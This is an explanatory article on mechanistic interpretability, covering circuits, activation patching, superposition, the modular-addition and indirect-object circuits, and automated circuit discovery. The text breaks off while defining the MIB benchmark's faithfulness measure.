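# How far trained neural networks can be read, circuit by circuit

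## What would it mean to read a trained network circuit by circuit?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training, an automatic procedure that starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Programmers write the training procedure and choose the network's layout, but they don't write the method the trained network uses to tell a dog from a car or pick the next word of a sentence. Training doesn't label the weights either, so someone with a copy of the network can print every weight and record every intermediate number as it runs, and still not know how it works.

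The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which lists the need for better concepts and methods among the open problems. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared this work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. The comparison is a little generous because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, did not start as source code.

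### Neurons, attention heads and the residual stream

A neuron computes one number, called its activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero, which is called a ReLU. With weights of 3 and −4 and a bias of −1, inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, while inputs of 1 and 1 give 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which becomes 0. The activation depends on the inputs, but the weights and bias are fixed once training ends.

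Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. MLP layers consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. Attention layers consist of heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's computation splits into two separate parts. One product of matrices (the QK circuit) determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and another (the OV circuit) determines what it copies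 from them.

The residual stream also shows why seeing a network's numbers is not enough to interpret them. Rotating every matrix that touches the stream in the same way changes the numbers in the stream but not the model's behavior, so the fifth number in a residual vector means nothing by itself. Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions.

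### Features, circuits and universality

Much of the vocabulary for reading networks comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay based mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They put forward three claims and called them speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often it is just one neuron.
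- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study these circuits rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The case they worked out in most detail is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. Images synthesised to excite these neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation became active. The weights also fit this interpretation. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights trace out a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the early one finds short tangent pieces all along the arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative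 weights at those places. Olah and colleagues then used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained neurons.

This is good evidence that the trained neurons detect curves. The account is incomplete, since the researchers didn't know the role of many smaller weights and couldn't rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, which was that curve detectors and another low-level feature appeared in several image networks of different design. If universality is false, each new network has to be read from scratch.

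### Five levels of reading

"Understanding a circuit" can refer to quite different achievements, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

1. Location: which parts of the network matter for a given behaviour.
2. Causal diagram: which of these parts influence which others, with an experiment behind each link.
3. Algorithm: what the parts compute, in steps that a person could follow with pencil and paper.
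4. Implementation: how particular weights carry out each step.
5. Proof: a derivation from the weights that uses the account to guarantee something about the network's behaviour.

Researchers have explained one very small network at every level. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with a single attention head and no MLP layer to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Location and diagram are almost trivial because information can reach the output by only two routes, through the head or directly from the last number in the list, and the direct route contributes almost nothing. The algorithm is to attend most to the largest number and copy it. For the implementation, the researchers found that the QK circuit consists almost entirely of one simple component, about 620 times larger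 than the next. This component gives each number roughly 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. The OV circuit is close to a copying table for all but the smallest six or seven numbers.

Proofs of such a network's accuracy get shorter as they use more of the interpretation, but they also guarantee less. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its true accuracy, which averages 99.92% over 151 trained networks. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that treats the circuits separately, and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. Still shorter proofs, which use more of the interpretation, guarantee 70% or less. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the interpretation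 leaves unexplained. It can't rule out that small unexplained effects, which cancel out in practice, add up instead, and the worst case grows with every component they pass through.

A proof shows understanding only if it is short and its guarantee is still close to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any mechanistic explanation by both criteria, whatever method produced it. For large networks, most experimental tools work at the levels of location and causal diagram.

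### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the same part's activation on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks the procedure into one run on each of two prompts and a third run on one of them, with a single activation copied from the run on the other.

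Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and that two heads, A and B, supply the whole score for "Rome". Head A carries the identity of the landmark. It adds 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on "The Louvre is in". Head B carries the fact that a city name should follow, and adds 2 on both. (The prompts come from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*; the heads and numbers are made up.)

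| Intervention on the Colosseum run | A adds | B adds | Score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Set A to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to zero | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Set A to its mean over both prompts | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Set B to its mean over both prompts | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Copy A from the Louvre run | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy B from the Louvre run | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Zero ablation flags both heads because both affect the score. Patching identifies only head A, which handles the difference between the two prompts. This makes patching more specific, but with this pair of prompts it can't reveal head B's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result supports claims only about behaviour on the prompts that produced it.

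The direction of copying matters as well. The clean prompt shows the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If a part C becomes active when either A or B does, noising A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still activates C. An experimenter who only noised them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but denoising them one at a time finds both. If C needs both A and B, noising each one separately finds both, while denoising each one separately finds neither.

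Researchers use path patching to go from locating components to drawing a causal diagram of them. Only one chosen later part receives the copied activation, and everything else receives the original. This distinguishes a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it through another head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once experiments have produced a candidate circuit, researchers need a way to measure whether it is the right one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave three measures that became standard reference points. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, a subset of its parts. Running C alone means ablating everything outside it. Let F be the average score on the task, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and let C∖K be C with a set of its parts, K, also ablated.

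- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Circuit and model should go on agreeing as parts of the circuit drop out of both.
- Minimality: for every part v in C there should be some set K of other parts of C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each part should make a difference in at least one setting.

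Wang and colleagues explain the need for all three with a model that contains two identical chains of parts, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task. Suppose the score is 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since |4 − 4| = 0. But if K is the whole of C₁, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 4. The gap of 4 shows that the circuit is incomplete. The union of the two chains passes the completeness test. It is also minimal, because with C₂ ablated, removing any single part of C₁ takes the score from 4 to 0.

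Checking completeness in full takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so researchers sample subsets or search for ones that fail the test. The scores also depend on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and instead replaced activations with their means over sentences that had the same grammar but unrelated names. Above all, these criteria evaluate a causal diagram, so a circuit can satisfy all of them even if nobody knows what its parts compute.

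### Superposition

It is easier to say what a part of a network computes if it does only one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features.

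One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features rarely occur together. Suppose the features have directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and each feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the two activations. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the input exactly by turning the negative readings into zero. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two features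 is read at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. Interference causes this loss, which happens less often when features are rarer. When each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about one non-empty input in twenty contains more than one feature. At 50%, more than half do.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds arrangements of this kind unaided. Their small networks squeeze n features x into m < n dimensions through a matrix W and try to recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a bias. If one leaves out the ReLU, the quantity that training minimises behaves like

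Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU the overlap is never worth its price, and the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With one, a negative overlap costs nothing as long as a single feature is present, as in the triangle above.

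With five features and two dimensions, the features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the two most important got a dimension each and the other three got none. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so each feature causes false readings of its neighbours, which the trained networks suppressed with a negative bias. In a simpler case with two features and one dimension, the network switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues also got small networks to compute absolute values on features in superposition, so superposition can be used for calculation as well as storage.

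These networks are tiny and their data is artificial, and the researchers themselves thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The experiments show that superposition can happen and when it helps a network, but not whether it explains the polysemantic neurons of large language models. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for recovering features, are based on the assumption that it largely does, and researchers challenged that assumption in 2026.

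If the hypothesis is right, it makes the level of implementation particularly hard to reach. In the triangle, a later neuron that takes input from the first feature with weight 1 automatically has a weight of −0.5 from each of the other two, so a reader of the weights sees three connections even when the computation needs only one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unneeded connections interference weights, and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining the network's behaviour on one input to describing the circuit that holds for all inputs.

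## Has any trained network been read completely?

Researchers have come closest with very small networks that do one mathematical task. They know the right answer for every input, and there are few enough inputs to run the network on all of them. The best-known case is a transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm, and the core of their account has held up. But they didn't explain how the neurons carry out their part of the computation, and other researchers soon found networks of almost the same design that add in a different way.

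### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, the count starts again from 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised the training pairs first and only much later began to add nearly all of the other pairs correctly.

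The network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so consecutive numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and goes through three steps for each.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, gives the coordinates of both numbers on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
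2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum, in line with two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The network then adds up the scores from the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores highest.

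In the sum 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the number 50 sits 22/113 of the way round the circle, because 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns of 113 with 22 left over. That puts it at 70.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.34, 0.94). The number 80 sits at 328.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.85, −0.53). The identities give 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79 for the cosine of the sum and 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62 for its sine. The point (0.79, 0.62) lies at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 sits on this circle.

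One circle would hardly be enough. At frequency 14 the number 25 is right next to 17 and scores 0.998, so a little noise could tip the balance. The other frequencies put 25 elsewhere. These are the scores of a few candidates if all five frequencies count equally:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
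| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores more than 33 does (1 scores the same), so the right answer wins by a wide margin.

### How good is the evidence?

Much of it comes straight from the weights. The embedding matrix has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of these. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The neurons' activations along the ten matching directions follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which account for 93% to 98% of the variation. A sum of five cosines with fitted coefficients accounts for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits.

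Ablations support the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits considerably raised the loss (the error that training minimises), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. These tests are very strong evidence that the network adds on circles. The 70% drop also shows that the network contains something besides this algorithm, although the loss was already so close to zero that the drop made no practical difference.

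The account is less complete for single neurons. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 don't fit it as well. More importantly, the identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and a ReLU neuron weights and adds its inputs but can't multiply them together. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but had treated the layer itself as a black box.

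### The clock and the pizza

Attention can do some of the multiplying, because a head weights one input by an amount that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing the attention so that both numbers always got the same weight. Their networks still learned to add modulo 59 and still put the numbers on circles, but they used an algorithm the paper calls the pizza instead of the clock that Nanda and colleagues had found.

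The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 (6 + 10 = 16, which is 4 on a clock), and in general all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, whichever side of the centre it lies. This takes an absolute value, which ReLUs can easily provide, and no multiplication of inputs. The score for answer c is

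|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When that distance is zero, the algorithm can't tell different sums apart. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in the trained network. When they left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right and failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles, each of which fails at different values of a − b, it got 91.4% right. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

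Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between fixed and free. The networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm fairly abruptly, at a point that depended on their width, and some seemed to mix the two. Many used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict criterion, about 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, compared with only 6% to 12% of the networks with two, three or four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study. The networks varied this much on a task simple enough for a child to learn from a clock face, which casts doubt on the strong form of universality, in which networks trained on the same task end up with the same circuits.

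### The hidden layer as a sum of rectangles

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron in the pizza networks works mainly at one frequency and has its own angle φ. Up to scaling, the neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). In the weights, the angle doubled very regularly from input to output, and the angles of the neurons at each frequency were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

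The layer adds up activation times output weight over all these neurons. This is how one estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

So the layer produces the required cosine without any neuron multiplying a cosine of a by a cosine of b. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by only 3% to 5% on average.

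They also explained why the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the logits of this pizza network as a whole, while the pizza formula accounted for only 86%. Anyone who looked only at the outputs would have picked the wrong algorithm. Most neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice their main one, which adds to the right answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weak.

The account fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks that differed only in their random start and training examples, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron the researchers checked, another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions, and the remaining 24 fit less well.

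Whether a network looks readable can also depend on the coordinates used to analyse it. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, attributes this result to listing the numbers in the wrong order. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by exponent instead of by size leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network adds the exponents.

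### A dispute over permutations

Addition on a circle is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where every element has an inverse. A harder example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of one-hidden-layer network to combine these rearrangements and came to different conclusions.

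Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the algorithm for addition to combining rearrangements. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements being combined, a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case in which the matrices are 1 and −1. Instead, almost every neuron they looked at took only a handful of values, which depended on the rearrangement's coset, a family such as "all rearrangements that move the object in place 4 to place 5".

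A pair of neurons can use cosets to test whether two rearrangements of five objects, done one after the other, take object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement could contribute −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it puts object 1 in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second could contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the contents of place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5. If object 1 goes to place 4, and the contents of place 4 then go to place 5, the contributions are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the contents of place 2 go to place 5 instead, the total is 4, and object 1 ends up elsewhere. One neuron is active when the total is positive, and another, with opposite signs, is active when it is negative, so activity in either means that object 1 did not end up in place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, identify any rearrangement of five objects.

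Much of the evidence fitted both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the logits correlate with a quantity computed from the matrices, but Stander and colleagues proved that a count of shared cosets would also correlate with that quantity. Experiments that altered the circuit in specific ways did more to distinguish the accounts. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as one would expect if all that matters is whether the contributions cancel. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect totals of either sign, left accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

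Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). The weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account only shuffle the vectors within each set. For S₅, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the five objects shuffles these vectors in the same way. The rearrangements that take one given vector to another form a coset, so it makes sense that both teams found evidence for their accounts.

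To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Their own account gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone. This largely settles the dispute in favour of the combined account, at least for the networks where the guarantee is high. For the other 55%, the account may be right and the proof too crude, or the networks may do something else.

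### Proof as a measure of understanding

Such a compact proof is about the strictest test of an interpretation that researchers have. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the example of a full reading given above. Every strategy has to assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained. They measured the unexplained part by counting the dimensions that a proof still has to check by brute force. Running every input leaves about a billion dimensions. The proof that guarantees 95% accuracy leaves about 16,000, and shorter proofs with weaker guarantees leave 4,000 to 8,000.

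A weak guarantee doesn't show that an interpretation is wrong, because the strength of a guarantee depends on mathematical skill as well as understanding. One strategy guarantees 70%, and a version that omits one of its bounding steps guarantees only 35% with about the same amount of computation. Yip and colleagues found that the rectangles in their adding network were off by 3% to 5%, but without trying all the inputs, they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error, depending on the frequency. Errors from overlapping rectangles partly cancel errors from gaps between them, and the researchers knew no fast way to calculate by how much.

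It is hard to see how to extend the method to a language model. Four was the longest list of numbers for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the full check, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts. Researchers would have to rely almost entirely on shorter proofs, whose worst-case assumptions compound from one component to the next. ReLU layers make this harder, since a series of them doesn't collapse into one simple operation as a series of matrix multiplications does. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right output, which exists for addition but not for most of what people ask of a language model. The method also has a narrow base so far, since the proofs for the three tasks come from overlapping teams and Jason Gross is an author on all of them.

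### Larger and less artificial networks

Work from 2026 has widened the range of tasks more than the size of the networks. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) keeps the set-up of Stander and colleagues and adds other ways of combining two rearrangements. In *MINAR* (2026), He, Jenne and colleagues used a graph neural network, which works on points joined by links and updates each point from its neighbours. They trained it to find the shortest distance from a starting point to each of the others. Their automatic search picked out a circuit with ten parameters from the network's 18,240 connections. This circuit carries out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a textbook method in which each point repeatedly takes the smallest value of "a neighbour's distance plus the length of the link to it". They trained the network on graphs of at most six points, but it also gave good estimates on graphs of up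 to 200.

This is a complete circuit for a useful algorithm, but the conditions were very favourable. The training method pushed unnecessary weights towards zero, and earlier theoretical work had already predicted both the algorithm and the ten parameters. The search was more informative on a second network, which He and colleagues trained to also determine which points can be reached from the start. This network had learned a shortcut, using the distances to determine which points were reachable.

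For networks that do something closer to real work, the best example is still the copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors that Olah and colleagues made by setting the weights by hand. In one way this is a stronger test than most of those above, because they had to work out the weights from their understanding of the algorithm. But the copy's close resemblance to the original doesn't guarantee that this understanding is complete, and curve detectors are only a small part of a large network.

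Nobody has a comparable account of a whole language model, and it isn't clear how one would check it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. They tested methods for finding circuits on transformers whose circuits were already known. To make such a transformer, researchers write a short program, compile it into weights, and then train a new transformer to keep the same computation with weights that look more like an ordinary network's.

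## Do the circuits found in language models hold up?

Nobody can yet read a whole language model, so researchers look for the circuit behind one narrow behaviour at a time. Many of these circuits reproduce the behaviour well, but another search, or the same search with reworded prompts, often finds a different circuit that does just as well. So it is safer to treat a published circuit as one subset of the model that can reproduce the behaviour than as the only mechanism behind it.

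### The indirect object circuit

In the best-known example, from 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other.

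Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output in three rounds of path patching, which changes what one head passes to one chosen later part of the model. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

1. Which heads affect the output directly? Three Name Mover Heads raise the score of the right name. They give it 59% of their attention on average and copy whatever they attend to. Two Negative Name Mover Heads do the opposite and lower the score of the names they attend to.
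2. Which heads affect where the Name Movers attend? Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from that name. They pass on both the name and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more.
3. Which heads supply the S-Inhibition Heads? At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John". Induction Heads attend to the word after it, with help from Previous Token Heads, which record at each word what the word before it was.

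The heads in the third round mostly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. When the researchers altered only the position information in the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the model's performance fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, performance fell less than 8% as much as it did with the S-Inhibition patch.

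Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three Name Movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over their role. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven groups.

Run alone, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It also passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion. This incompleteness did not show up in the faithfulness score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head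 circuit missed it by 0.46.

The account led to a useful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. An extra mention of "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" did not raise it. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

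Later tests of the circuit have had mixed results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it gives the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts of the same kind. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs.

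The backup heads also make it hard to rank components by importance, because patching the Name Movers has little effect when other heads can replace them. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching gives the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14. Holding later heads at their original values, which keeps them from compensating, raised the Name Movers' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

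### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of expert work. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, divides the job into three steps: choose a behaviour and a way to score it, describe the model as a graph, and prune the graph. Automated methods take over the last step. The graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. It has roughly 32,000 edges, because every component can pass information to all later ones through the residual stream and each head has three inputs (its queries, keys and values).

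ACDC, a method from 2023, tests edges one at a time, working from the output back towards the input. It replaces the activation on an edge with the one from a corrupted prompt and uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, and otherwise it restores the edge. This takes tens of thousands of runs even for a model as small as GPT-2.

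Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the task score changes as one activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every edge. The estimate for an edge is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

EAP needs two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradient. But the estimate is good only if the gradient stays about the same between the two prompts. Suppose an activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one, and the task score rises one-for-one with the activation until it reaches 1, then stays flat. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 using the gradient at the clean end, which is 0, and 4 using the gradient at the corrupted end, which is 1.

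EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × average gradient along the way.

With the activation at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 gives the true effect of 1.

This works out exactly because the activation in the example moves at a steady pace. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that activations often move unevenly. If four equal steps of the input moved the activation from 0 to 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, the gradient would be 1 during the first two steps and 0 during the last two, and EAP-IG would estimate the effect as 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the distance the activation moves in that step, which gives 0.5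 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.

A third family of methods, including Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains the switches to keep the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Khadka trained one program to prune graphs for twelve behaviours. After a little extra training on each of seven new behaviours, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. A separate search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits and takes less compute. All these methods automate only the search, so a person still has to work out what the parts compute.

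### Results on a shared benchmark

Researchers used to choose their own tasks and metrics to evaluate each new method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with an online leaderboard and a private test set. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. The pretrained models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

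MIB defines faithfulness as a ratio. If m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, then

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

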